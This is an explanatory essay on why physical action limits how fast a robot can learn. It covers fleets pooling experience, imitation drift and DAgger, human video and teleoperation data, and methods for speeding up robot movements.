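# Sample efficiency of embodied learning: why acting in the world limits how fast one system can gather experience

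## What is the argument that acting in the world slows learning?

Sample efficiency is how much a learner improves per unit of experience, such as a trial or an hour of practice. It matters most in embodied learning, where a machine with a body, usually a robot, learns from what happens when it acts. A chess program can play itself as fast as its processors allow, but a robot learning to pour tea has to wait for the liquid to flow on every attempt.

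A robot acting in the world gathers at most an hour of experience in an hour, however fast its computer, so a skill that takes a lot of practice takes a lot of time. A hundred robots that run the same software and share their experience might gather a hundred hours in the same hour, and a robot learning alone would then fall behind them. The limit on a single robot is close to arithmetic, but how much practice real skills need and how much one robot gains from another's experience are much less obvious.

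### One arm, one plug

Suppose a robot arm has to learn to push a plug into a socket. Robotics laboratories often use this task because the fit is tight and a small position error is enough to cause failure. The arm's *policy* is the learned rule that turns sensor readings (camera images, joint angles, forces) into its next movement. The policy is a neural network in most of the recent robot-learning systems that Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) review in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*.

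An *episode* is one attempt at the task, from the starting position to success, failure or time-out. In the version used in *Event2Reward* (2026), a paper on scoring robots' progress, the arm starts with the plug already in its gripper. A human operator counts the episode as a success when the plug is fully in the socket, and the episode times out if that hasn't happened after 190 control steps. A person or machine then has to pull the plug out and return the arm to the start. This step, called a reset, also takes time.

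In *imitation learning*, a person performs the task, usually by steering a robot arm by remote control, and the policy learns to reproduce the recorded actions. In *Behavioral Cloning for Robotic Connector Assembly*, Kernbach, Bargmann and colleagues (2026) recorded 300 human insertions of a car-door connector from different starting positions, which took 68 minutes. Policies trained on the recordings succeeded in all 90 test trials. Across five connector shapes, with 300 demonstrations for each, the average success rate was 92.8%.

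In *reinforcement learning*, the policy tries actions, a signal scores the result (for example, 1 if a plug is seated and 0 otherwise), and training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave a robot arm a single demonstration and automatic rules that steered it back when it strayed or got stuck. After eight minutes of training, the policy inserted the plug in 50 of 50 tests with the steering rules switched off. A policy trained only to imitate 20 demonstrations succeeded in 2 of 50.

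The same experiment illustrates sample efficiency. An older reinforcement-learning method called SERL, with 20 demonstrations to start from and the same eight minutes, scored 0 of 50. Both methods used the same arm for the same amount of time, so the difference lies in how much each learned from a minute of practice. The result is limited, though, because the plug and socket started in the same place every time in this comparison, whereas Kernbach and colleagues varied the start over a range of two centimetres.

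### The argument in steps

1. Some skills need data from the learner's own actions. Records of people or other machines at the task do not suffice.
2. Physical events take a fixed time. A faster computer does not make a plug slide into a socket any sooner.
3. One body does one thing at a time.
4. So a system with one body gains at most one hour of experience per hour.
5. Digital copies can pool what they learn. They have the same weights (the learned numbers inside the network), and they can exchange records of their trials or updated weights.
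6. So N bodies that run copies of one policy gain up to N hours of experience per hour, and an isolated learner, which has only its own experience, falls behind.

The connector policies above learned from a person's recordings alone, which challenges the claim that some skills need the learner's own actions. The argument for the claim is that a policy also needs data on what to do after a small mistake. Luo and colleagues explain that if the gripper drifts slightly to one side, it may reach a position that no demonstration covers, and the policy may then have no good action to take. Practice produces data from those positions.

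An experiment with three types of plug fits this account. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), five hours of demonstrations produced a policy that succeeded 10% of the time. Two more hours of human work, in which a person took over from the running policy to correct it, raised the success rate to 53.3%. Each measured rate came from only ten trials. Another method of learning from human takeovers reached only 20%, so the learning method mattered as well as the source of the data.

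Demonstrations may also limit how well a policy can perform. According to the survey *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025), a policy that only imitates cannot do better than what it imitates. Practice can take a policy past that limit. Liu and colleagues started one training run from a mediocre 99-step demonstration, and the resulting policy needed 54 steps.

There is more agreement about the time that physical events take. Most reinforcement-learning benchmarks work like a turn-based game, in which the environment waits for the learner's response before it changes. *Physical Atari* (2026) contrasts this with the physical world, which keeps changing while the learner computes. In *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues (2026) built a system that plays an Atari video game using a camera pointed at the screen and a hardware device that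 stands in for the keyboard. Ten million training steps took about 19 days, or roughly a sixth of a second per step. With the camera but without the keyboard hardware, the same number took more than eight days. They conclude that reinforcement learning in the real world "cannot be arbitrarily accelerated". The time a trial takes is not quite fixed, however, since engineers can make a robot arm move faster up to a point.

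A robot can gather at most one hour of experience per hour, and in practice it gathers less. The car-door insertions took a person about six seconds each, so 300 of them account for about 30 of the 68 minutes. Resets and everything else took more than half the time. Trial and error on hardware also requires supervision and wears out the equipment.

All this matters to the question of who learns fastest only because robots can pool what they learn. An engineer can load one robot arm's weights onto a hundred others, but a person who has learned to fit plugs cannot copy the skill into somebody else's head. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, describes many instances of an AI system that act in the world in parallel and share what they learn at high bandwidth. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued that such sharing gives digital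 systems an edge over brains. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) provides some direct evidence from fleets of up to 96 robots. When every robot ran for the same length of time, larger fleets gathered more experience and generally performed better.

Pooling experience works best when the robots' bodies match, but they never match exactly. *Intelligence Across Embodiments* (2026) points out that actuators wear and sensors drift, so even a single robot's body changes over the years. A small change can sometimes break a policy. When Zhou and colleagues shifted the cropped camera picture by five pixels, their agent's score fell from 49% of human level to 2%. That agent learned with a decade-old algorithm, and the drop is probably closer to a worst case than a typical one. Still, N bodies yield at most N useful hours of experience per hour, and differences between them can make the yield considerably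 lower.

### Two meanings of "sequential"

The word "sequential" fits two quite different limits on the arm, and the argument goes wrong if they run together.

The number of robot bodies limits how much experience a system can gather at once. An arm that is pushing a plug into a socket cannot open a drawer at the same time, or make a second attempt at the socket. Ten arms can make ten attempts at once, and the only obstacle to adding arms is their cost.

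Dependence between trials also slows learning, because some trials can't be chosen until the results of earlier ones are in. An arm that still misses the socket learns nothing about what to do when the plug jams halfway, because it never gets that far. Running the same untrained policy on a hundred arms produces a hundred misses. These provide more information than one miss would, especially if the arms try different corrections, but the trials about jamming still have to wait until some version of the policy can reach the socket.

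Robot learners deal with this by working in rounds. In each round they gather data, pool the results, update the policy, and use what they found to choose the next actions. *Mulligan* (2026) applies this method to tasks that end in a tight insertion. A person first records a round of demonstrations on a real arm. In later rounds, an operator watches every episode and may take over to correct the policy.

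Extra robots shorten a round of trials or let it include more of them, but they do not by themselves reduce the number of rounds. The need to wait for earlier results before choosing the next trial is therefore harder to overcome than a shortage of robots. Trying many options in one round helps somewhat, and theorists have calculated how much for some simple problems.

The difficulty grows when a system tries to improve how it learns, the subject of the review by Luo and colleagues. To evaluate a new training procedure, the system must run at least one round of learning with it and then test the result in physical trials. This whole process yields only one data point about training procedures, so such data accumulates far more slowly than data about individual movements.

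### How long a skill takes

The whole argument fits into one identity:

time to a skill = experience needed ÷ experience gathered per hour

It comes with a floor. The time cannot fall below the number of rounds multiplied by the shortest time in which one round can finish. In symbols, let E be the hours of practice that the skill needs, G the hours of practice gathered per hour on the clock, R the number of rounds and d the shortest duration of a round. Then the time T satisfies

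T ≥ max(E / G, R × d)

G is at most 1 for one body and at most N for N bodies. Sample efficiency affects E, because a more efficient learner needs less practice to gain the same skill.

If a skill needs 1,000 hours of practice in at least 20 successive rounds, and each round takes at least half an hour, then learning it takes at least 10 hours, even if the practice within each round runs in parallel.

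| Robots | Practice time alone (E / G) | Floor (R × d) | Shortest possible time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 hours | 10 hours | 1,000 hours |
| 10 | 100 hours | 10 hours | 100 hours |
| 100 | 10 hours | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 1,000 | 1 hour | 10 hours | 10 hours |

The isolated robot needs about six weeks of uninterrupted practice, while the group of 100 needs less than half a day. Adding another 900 robots doesn't shorten the time further. If resets take up half of every hour, G halves, so the single robot needs 2,000 hours and it takes 200 robots to reach the floor. The table also assumes that an hour from any robot is equally useful. Where copies repeat one another's mistakes, the group needs more than 1,000 hours in total and its advantage shrinks.

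A method can do badly on E and still learn in less time. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) compares three reinforcement-learning methods in simulation. One of them, PPO, is less sample-efficient than the other two, yet it often reached strong performance sooner because it collected experience from 2,048 simulated environments at once. A single physical arm can't gather experience in parallel, so its G is at most 1 and it can learn faster only by needing less practice.

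The argument is weak for easy skills. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, cites real robots that learned assembly, cable routing and moving objects in 25 to 50 minutes, and the plug task took eight. On tasks like these, an arm working alone loses only minutes compared with a fleet. It falls further behind when the skills are hard or very numerous. Suppose a household robot needed 10,000 skills, each as easy as the plug task. One arm would have to practise non-stop for about 56 days. A hundred arms that split the list and pooled the results would finish in a little over 13 hours, and the floor on learning time would hardly matter because no skill has to wait for another. But on one difficult skill that takes hundreds of rounds, a large fleet may spend much of its time waiting for results.

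### Turing's choice in 1948

The mathematician Alan Turing compared learning in the world with learning without it in a 1948 report, *Intelligent Machinery*. He suggested that one way to build a thinking machine was to take a man and replace every part with machinery: television cameras, microphones, loudspeakers, wheels and "handling servo-mechanisms", with an enormous computer controlling it from a distance. The machine should "roam the countryside" to find things out for itself. Turing thought this was probably the "sure" way, but rejected it as "too slow and impracticable".

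Turing did not work out how many hours of experience a machine could gather in an hour. In his 2011 essay *Alan Turing on Embodied Intelligence*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks attributes the rejection to the technology of the time. But Turing's report does contain an early idea similar to the pooling step. He called it "cultural search", meaning that people learn largely from the people around them.

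Turing instead proposed to see how far a "brain" could get more or less without a body. He listed games, the learning of languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics. Several of these need little contact with the outside world, so a machine can try things and check the results at the speed of its own circuits. Brooks notes that games, translation and mathematics made up much of the first decade of AI research. It is doubtful that Turing's report caused this, since it remained unpublished until 1970 and many early researchers had never heard of it. Brooks leaves open whether Turing set the direction or merely predicted it.

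Turing wrote that learning languages would be the most impressive of the five achievements on his list, but that it seemed to depend too much on sense organs and locomotion. Language models have since learned languages from text, without sense organs or the ability to move.

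## Which skills need practice, and which can be learned by watching?

The argument about embodied learning depends on some skills needing data from the learner's own actions. If robots could learn everything from recordings of people, the pace of one robot's practice would hardly matter, because thousands of people could make recordings at the same time and every new robot could start with all of them. There is a good theoretical reason why recordings alone can fail, but by late 2026 robots trained largely on video of people had made beds in homes they had never been in before.

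### Why imitation drifts

A policy that only imitates can drift into positions that no demonstration covers, where its errors compound. If a policy learned to steer a car from a driver who never left the middle of the lane, one slight error may bring the car close to the kerb. The policy is more likely to make another mistake there, which takes the car further from the middle.

Most machine learning doesn't have this problem. A program that misidentifies one photograph receives the same next photograph as it would have otherwise, whereas a policy's actions determine what it sees next. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much damage this can do. Take a task of T steps, each with a cost between 0 (fine) and 1 (completely wrong). Let ε be the share of steps on which the policy chooses a different action from the expert, measured in the situations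 that the expert meets. Then

extra cost compared with the expert ≤ εT²

T is squared because a mistake can happen at any of the T steps and can spoil all the steps after it. If a policy disagrees with the expert once in 1,000 steps (ε = 0.001) and T = 100, the bound is 0.001 × 100² = 10 ruined steps per run on average. For a task of 1,000 steps, the bound is 1,000, so the policy might ruin the entire run.

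This quadratic growth is a worst case, but some problems do show it. Suppose every step after the first mistake is lost. Then about 90% of the hundred-step runs have no mistakes, the rest lose about half their steps, and the average loss is 4.9 steps per run. In many tasks, a mistake does less damage. For example, a robot that folds a towel a centimetre off the line can usually still make the next fold.

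### Letting the learner make its own mistakes

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". It works like this:

1. An expert performs the task, and the policy trains on the recording.
2. The policy attempts the task itself, mistakes included.
3. For every situation the policy got into, the expert supplies the action that the expert would have taken there.
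4. The policy trains again on all the data so far, and the process returns to step 2.

The recordings now show the car near the kerb and the right way to steer back. Step 2 produces *on-policy data*, which is experience from the policy being trained rather than from a person or an older policy.

Let ε now be the error rate in the situations that the policy itself reaches. Ross and colleagues show that the number of extra ruined steps is then at most uεT, where u is the most steps that a single wrong action can ruin if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can correct the mistake almost immediately, u is about 1, and the bound in the example falls from 10 ruined steps to 0.1. If recovery takes five steps, the bound is 0.5. But if nobody can correct the mistake, as when a robot drops a glass, u can be as large as T, and DAgger's bound is then 10, the same as for plain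 imitation.

The comparison of 10 with 0.1 slightly overstates DAgger's advantage because it uses the same ε for both. Agreeing with an expert 999 times in 1,000 is harder in the messy situations a learner gets into than in the tidy ones an expert stays in. Still, DAgger did better than earlier methods when Ross and colleagues tried it on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros.

DAgger only needs the learner to act and an expert to say what it should have done. It doesn't need a score for success or exploration by trial and error, so it requires much less than reinforcement learning. Both limits on speed still return, because a body has to carry out the attempts and each round has to wait for the policy from the round before. In the theoretical guarantee, the number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to the length of the task if u stays constant.

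On a real robot, the expert's part is awkward because a person would have to say what they would have done at every instant, without feeling the result, while an unreliable policy moves a heavy arm. In *human-gated* DAgger, which Kelly and colleagues introduced for driving in 2019, a person watches the policy run, takes over when it is about to go wrong, steers back to safety and returns control. Only the stretches under human control go into the training data. The human corrections in the experiment with three types of plug came from takeovers of this kind.

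The method requires a person's attention for as long as the robot practises. Vedder writes in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* that robotics laboratories now build the later stages of training on DAgger, but that people can't keep correcting a model by hand for every new task until it is reliable. He expects reinforcement learning, mostly in simulation, to replace these manual corrections.

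### What a recording leaves out

Learning by watching has a separate problem, which would remain even if the policy never drifted. A recording contains only what the demonstrator did and what happened next, so the learner cannot see what would have happened if the demonstrator had done something else.

A common example is a driving policy that learns from recordings of a driver and whose camera can see the brake light on the dashboard. Braking turns the light on, so in the recordings the light is on whenever the driver is braking. A policy can fit these recordings very well by learning to brake when the light is on. On the road it fails to brake, because the light stays off until it brakes. More recordings of the same kind won't help, because the light and the braking occur together in all of them. A short drive with the policy in control would reveal the mistake.

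This is known as causal confusion, and Vedder attributes it to imitation being purely observational. In his example, early chat models, which were trained to imitate, relied on earlier statements in a conversation, so they used their own wrong answers as evidence that those answers were right. Reinforcement learning has since removed most of this behaviour.

The causal argument supports a weaker claim than the argument about drift. Someone has to try the other actions, but it doesn't have to be the learner. A robot can also learn something about the results of a bad grasp from records of another robot's clumsy attempts.

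The best-known evidence from animals is an experiment that the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein published in 1963. They raised ten pairs of kittens mostly in the dark and gave them about three hours a day in a lit cylinder with striped walls. One kitten of each pair walked around in a harness, which a bar connected to a small gondola that carried the other kitten through the same movements. Both saw roughly the same moving stripes, but only one caused the motion by walking.

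The walking kittens learned to stretch out their paws as a surface came near, but the carried kittens did not. Held and Hein also used a "visual cliff", a sheet of glass with a shallow drop visible on one side and a deep one on the other. The walking kittens always stepped down on the shallow side, while the carried kittens showed no clear preference.

This experiment supports only limited conclusions. It used only ten pairs of kittens, the carried kittens may have paid less attention to the stripes, and all the animals had grown up without normal light. It also tested very basic skills that connect sight to movement, far from a task like folding a towel. Watching was not enough for the carried kittens to learn these skills, but they needed little practice. After two days of moving freely in a lit room, they behaved normally when Held and Hein tested them again.

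### How far recordings have carried robots

*How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026), an October survey of sources of robot data, begins by contrasting robot data with language data. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the world held about 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of usable text. No comparable stock of robot data exists, so companies have to make their own.

For a long time, people usually taught robots by *teleoperation*, demonstrating tasks by remote control. The recordings suit the robot very well because they come from its own joints and cameras. But Potter points out that every hour of recording occupies both a robot and a person, that operators often can't feel what the robot is touching, and that only a fraction of the data is useful. The work is also monotonous. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your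 job* (2026) describes an operator who may spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee.

Teleoperation removes the need for practice, but a robot still gathers only one hour of experience per hour. The roboticist Ken Goldberg has pointed out that in warehouses where people generate robot data, eight hours of work yield eight hours of data (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year*).

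Developers have therefore looked for recordings that don't need a robot. In *Universal Manipulation Interface*, Chi, Xu and colleagues (2024) built a handheld gripper with a camera on it. The camera records a person doing a task anywhere, and a robot with a similar gripper can learn from the recording. *Egocentric* video, which people film from their own point of view as they work, is even cheaper to collect. The number of people willing to wear a camera now limits how fast recordings can be gathered, and there are far more of these people than there are robots.

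In *Smooth Exponentials for Robotics* (2026), the roboticist Eric Jang estimates the size of the datasets companies now train on. He gives only orders of magnitude, so each range below runs from one to nine of the unit he names. The last column converts each range into years of continuous recording.

| Kind of data | Hours | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Egocentric video of people | 1 to 9 million | 114 to 1,030 |
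| Hand-held grippers | 100,000 to 900,000 | 11 to 103 |
| Teleoperated robots, several types | 10,000 to 90,000 | 1 to 10 |
| High-quality demonstrations on the robot in question | 1 to 9 | under half a day |

Some of this data is free to anyone. *EgoSuite-Open100K from Lightwheel* (Paxton, 2026) presents an open collection of 100,000 hours of egocentric video of tasks ranging from cleaning to construction. There is also a commercial market. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) reports on Memories.ai, a startup that recruits gig workers to film their physical work and whose customers include three leading AI laboratories.

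The largest project to have published numbers is Index, from the humanoid-robot company Figure, which pays people to use an app to film themselves doing housework or their jobs. Figure's *Introducing Index* reports more than 16 million videos and over 44,000 weekly users after four months. *Figure正式发布Index* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 智东西, reports that Figure had paid contributors $15 million by August 2026 and promised to spend over $1 billion on data and computing in the following year. Index processes about 30 minutes of video every second. At that rate, it would process 43,200 hours of footage a day, or nearly five years' worth, if it ran nonstop.

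In September 2026 Figure tested how much this footage helps. It rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and sent in robots running a new model, Helix 2.5, to tidy a living room, make a bed and fold towels. Figure had collected no data in these homes, and the toys, towels and bedding were new to the robots. A trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole job without human intervention. *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (爱范儿, 2026) reports that the robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%. A model with the same design and training on the three chores, but without the Index video, had a 9% success rate.

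This is strong evidence that watching people helps, but it doesn't show that watching is enough. 腾讯科技 reports in *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* that both models had also trained on data for these three chores, which Figure had collected elsewhere, so the test covered new homes and objects but not new chores. The model that scored 9% started from random weights, so the test doesn't show how the video compares with an equal amount of robot data. Some of Figure's peers say that the model does not generalise at all, according to 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with success in more than half of the trials in unfamiliar homes, unless "generalise" means learning new chores.

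Jang used to think that home robots would need millions of hours of teleoperation in customers' homes. He now believes that a model can learn most of what it needs from other kinds of data, then learn to control the real robot with only a small amount of data from it. Evidence from general-purpose AI models is consistent with this view. Vedder says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, whose training included both egocentric video and teleoperation, can control robots on basic tasks with no further training.

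### A gap of 100,000 years

Goldberg (2025) gives a much gloomier estimate in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*. He estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view all the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset reported at the time held about one year of recordings and had taken a little under a year to collect. At that rate, collecting as much robot data as the model was trained on would take about 100,000 years.

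Fifteen trillion tokens are about 11 trillion words, which would take someone reading 250 words a minute without stopping roughly 86,000 years to read.

The conclusion depends on several assumptions, and none of them is safe:

- Robots need as much data as language models, and an hour of reading is worth an hour of robot movement. There is no obvious reason why either should be true.
- Collection continues at one year of data per year. It has already sped up a great deal. At the rate of Index, 100,000 years of footage would take about 56 years.
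- Only recordings that combine video with a robot's motor commands count. By this standard, Index contributes nothing.

The last assumption matters most, and Goldberg defends it. YouTube alone holds about 35,000 years of video, but he argues that nobody can reliably extract precise three-dimensional movements from flat images, and that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. The Helix result weakens this argument but does not refute it. Imprecise footage raised the success rate sixfold, but the robots still needed data with motor commands to do the chores.

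Goldberg uses his figure to argue that companies should combine learning with conventional engineering, use robots for narrow tasks, and collect data while the robots do paid work. He does not treat the figure as a forecast. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, gathered 22 years of robot data in four years by sorting more than 100 million packages. That is far more than the one year in his calculation, but sorting packages involves much less variety than working in a home.

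### Are substitutes good enough?

Sergey Levine, a roboticist at Berkeley, co-founded Physical Intelligence. He told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that the company aims to build models that could control any robot in any task. In his 2025 essay *Sporks of AGI*, he argues against relying on simulation, human video or hand-held grippers in place of robot data. He compares these substitutes to a spork, which can be used as a spoon or a fork but isn't very good as either.

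Levine argues that human video can teach a robot only behaviours that the video captures and the robot's body can carry out. The model must also treat the person and the robot as similar enough for what it learns from one to apply to the other. A more powerful model is better at telling a human hand from a metal gripper, so it is more likely to learn that people act one way and robots another. Engineers can hide the difference, for instance by removing hands from the picture, but this also removes information that a powerful model could use. Levine concludes that substitutes such as human video can supplement real robot data but can't replace it.

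Some readers raised good objections in replies to the essay. One wrote that training on the real thing is obviously best, and that the useful question is how much of it a robot needs. Tennis players build most of their skill in drills before they move on to real opponents. Another reader argued that a robot with dexterous hands resembles a person more than it resembles a robot with a simple gripper, so human video would be the better source of training data for humanoids.

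The evidence from 2026 favours the first of these readers. In Figure's tests, performance rose predictably with the amount of human video, whereas Levine's argument implies that the video should become less useful as models improve. But the most successful training recipes still finish with data from the robot itself, as Levine recommends. The remaining dispute is mostly about the proportion of robot data, which by Jang's figures is already a very small share of the hours.

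Reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton make a broader case for practice in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that AI developers have used nearly all of the best human data, and that a system that only imitates people can't discover what people don't know. They therefore expect future systems to learn mainly from their own actions and the consequences. Their main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for mathematics, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more by trial and error.

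One reply is that AlphaProof needed those human proofs to get started, and Vedder expects robotics to follow the same order, with imitation first and practice later. A more serious difficulty is that robots can't practise as fast as a computer can check proofs. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that learning from physical experience takes as long as the actions take, and suggest that this may naturally limit how fast AI can improve itself.

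### Where practice still seems necessary

The skills robots have learned most easily from watching involve touching very little. Figure's *Project Go-Big* describes how the company trained robots in 2025 to find their way through cluttered rooms using only video recorded from people's point of view. A robot walking around a sofa needs to know where to go, and video shows this.

Video contains much less information about force. A person lifting a full carton of milk looks almost the same as one lifting an empty carton, but grips it differently. Special gloves could record some of the force, but a robot's fingers have their own friction and give, so the right pressure for a person may be wrong for the robot. Some practice with its own hands seems hard to avoid. Not every task that involves contact requires practice, though. Recordings alone were enough for the car-door connectors because they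 covered the small range of starting positions the robot would face. Practice becomes more important when the objects and positions vary too much for demonstrations to cover.

The theoretical case for practice is strongest for learning to recover from one's own errors, because each policy fails in its own way. A demonstrator can deliberately include some mistakes and corrections, but can't know which mistakes a particular policy will make until someone runs it.

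The last few per cent of reliability depend on practice for the same reason, and failures take longer to collect as they become rarer. A robot that folds towels correctly 56% of the time produces plenty of failures to learn from in an afternoon. One that fails once in 1,000 attempts needs about 30,000 attempts to produce 30 failures. At two minutes per towel, that is 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of nonstop folding for a single robot.

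## How far can physical practice be speeded up?

The six-week estimate for towel folding is based on an assumed two minutes per towel. A robot that folded twice as fast would collect its 30 failures in three weeks. It would still gather one hour of experience per hour, but with twice as many attempts in each, so the skill would take fewer hours of practice (a smaller E). Engineers can also raise G, the hours of practice per clock hour, by cutting the time a robot spends waiting for resets and repairs. Physics limits how fast the robot can move, but most of the waiting comes from how people run the training.

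### Events that no computer can hurry

A faster robot or computer does not shorten the time an object takes to fall or a pendulum takes to swing. An object dropped from a height h lands after √(2h/g) seconds, where g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 metres per second squared), so a fall from one metre takes 0.45 seconds. A pendulum of length L swings out and back in about 2π√(L/g) seconds, or 2 seconds for a length of one metre.

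Friction can set a limit too. Suppose a robot carries a parcel on a flat tray, and the coefficient of friction between them is 0.5. The parcel slips if the tray accelerates at more than 0.5 × 9.8 = 4.9 metres per second squared. If the tray starts and ends at rest, it needs at least 0.9 seconds to travel one metre without the parcel slipping, however strong the motors are. The robot could go faster by tilting the tray or gripping the parcel.

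After a fast movement, the arm vibrates and anything hanging from it swings, so the outcome of a trial may not be clear until everything is still. In *Does Imitation Learning Preserve Temporal Robustness in Dexterous Manipulation?*, Enwerem, Baras and Belta (2026) simulated a robot that inserts a parcel into a receptacle, and counted a trial as a success only if the parcel stayed in place for 0.4 seconds after release.

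Some outcomes take much longer to appear. If a glue needs a day to set, a robot has to wait a day to find out whether a joint holds. This lengthens the round (d), but the robot can glue 50 other joints in the meantime. The delay slows learning most when the robot needs each result before it can decide how to glue the next joint.

### Motors, heat and force

To follow the same path in half the time, an arm has to move at twice the speed with four times the acceleration. Its motors need four times as much torque (turning force) to accelerate the arm. Torque in an electric motor is roughly proportional to the current, and the heat in the windings rises with the square of the current. The heat from accelerating the arm therefore increases 16-fold per second, or eightfold per movement. The torque that holds the arm up doesn't change, so total heating increases by less. Still, an arm that can make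 one very fast movement may overheat if it repeats that movement all day.

Moving faster also changes the task. A plug that travels at twice the speed has four times the kinetic energy when it hits the rim of the socket. Water that stays in a cup at low speed can spill at high speed. A policy that learned the task at low speed has no experience of these situations, so its errors can compound as they do when a driving policy strays from the middle of the lane.

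### Running policies faster than their demonstrations

Imitation adds a delay that has little to do with physics, because the robot copies the pace of a person working by remote control. *SpeedTuning* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that an operator using ALOHA, a popular two-armed teleoperation system, needs over 15 seconds to cut some tape and attach it to a box, while people using their own hands need less than five. In 2025 and 2026, several groups published ways to remove this delay.

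The simplest way to speed up a robot's practice is to merge neighbouring steps in the demonstrations, so that each command covers more distance, and then retrain the policy. This soon fails if every part of the task speeds up equally. *Faster Imitation by Re-timing Demonstrations Within the Controller Limit* (Li, Liu and Zhao, 2026) tested this in simulation with an arm that moves a can. The policy succeeded 87% of the time at 1.5 times the demonstration speed, 60% at double speed and 1% at triple speed.

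Li and colleagues trace the collapse to the arm's controller, which could move the gripper at most five centimetres along each axis in a twentieth of a second. Many merged commands required larger movements, so the arm fell short and ended up in positions that could not be predicted from the training data. When they merged steps only as far as the controller could follow, the success rate was 96%, but the demonstrations ran only 1.25 times as fast. The same rule allowed a speedup of up to 1.89 times on a harder task, where the operators had left more slack.

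Other methods speed up some parts of a task more than others. Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *DemoSpeedup*, accelerate the stretches where a model trained on the demonstrations is least certain of the next action, since precision probably matters less there. Their policies ran up to three times as fast. *EgoSpeedUp* (2026) takes the pace of each phase from people doing the same task. The method of Cao, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaTempo*, compares demonstrations to find the phases that people consistently hurry through and those they take slowly. They tested it on a real two-armed robot, with 30 trials per task:

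| Task | Successes, original policy | Successes, faster policy | Time, original | Time, faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up a cube | 22 | 28 | 11.2 s | 6.1 s |
| Sorting | 15 | 14 | 35.6 s | 18.2 s |
| Pouring | 26 | 26 | 32.2 s | 18.3 s |
| Folding | 18 | 23 | 30.3 s | 14.2 s |
| Stacking cups | 22 | 20 | 17.9 s | 7.8 s |
| Fast conveyor belt | 2 | 29 | 6.9 s | 3.2 s |

The faster policies took half as long on average, and the overall success rate rose from 58% to 78%. Most of that gain came from the conveyor belt task, where a slow robot misses passing objects. On the other five tasks, the rate rose only from 69% to 74%, so doubling the speed had little effect on reliability there.

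*SAIL* (Arachchige, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports speedups of 1.8 to 3.2 times on seven real tasks, with ten trials each. Success rates ranged from 30% for folding cloth to 100% for a baking task. The fastest robot wiped a board and succeeded in seven of ten trials, while a simpler, slower method succeeded in nine. Typical failures at high speed included missed grasps, collisions with cups and dropped fruit. In simulation, the arm sometimes threw a can out of the workspace because of its momentum.

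Arachchige and colleagues also describe a limit that comes from computing. A robot can't act on a camera image until its computer has processed the image, so in the meantime it carries out movements from its previous plan. If it moves too fast, it runs out of planned movements before the next plan is ready. Faster computers and cameras would raise this limit.

Reinforcement learning can find the right pace by trial and error. Yuan and colleagues used one policy to choose the movements and trained a second to choose the speed. Together, the policies completed six tasks more than 2.4 times as fast. A robot pouring almonds opened the lid quickly, slowed down to pour, then sped up again to put the can back, finishing in 200 steps instead of 500. But learning the pace also takes practice, and on the real robots they stopped training before performance had levelled off.

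The parcel experiment shows that these gains can end abruptly. Enwerem and colleagues wrote a fixed sequence of movements for the robot, which delivered the parcel in 58 of 64 trials at double speed, 19 at 2.5 times and one at triple speed. They also trained a policy on demonstrations of these movements at up to double speed. Its success rate fell from 100% at normal speed to 53% at double speed, mostly because it misaligned the parcel during insertion. Double speed applied only to the part after the grasp, so the whole task shortened from 14.1 to 10.2 seconds. All such multiples depend on how slow the original movements were, and they don't show how close a robot is to its physical limit.

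The benefit for practice is smaller still, because only the movement gets faster. In the car-door recordings, the insertions took about 30 of the 68 minutes. Doubling their speed would cut the session to 53 minutes, and making them instantaneous would cut it to 38. Most of these methods also start from demonstrations or policies that already do the task. An untrained policy moving erratically at double speed would probably break more things.

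### Smaller bodies

A smaller robot can move and react faster. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) imagines "ems", emulations of human brains that run on computers at various speeds. He argues that a faster mind suits a proportionally smaller body, so an em that thinks 1,000 times as fast as a person would have a body about a millimetre tall.

This linear rule fits muscle-driven movements. Suppose a body shrinks to a tenth of its size in every direction. Its muscles have a hundredth of the cross-section, and so roughly a hundredth of the strength, but they move a thousandth of the mass. The limbs accelerate at ten times the rate over a tenth of the distance, so each movement takes a tenth of the time.

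When a body shrinks, its gravity-driven movements speed up only by the square root of the reduction in size, which follows from the formulas for falling and swinging. A body a tenth of the size topples about 3.2 times as fast, and one a thousandth of the size topples about 32 times as fast. Even the 32-fold speedup would look slow to a mind running at 1,000 times human speed, which is why Hanson says that gravity would seem weaker to such an em (an emulated human mind).

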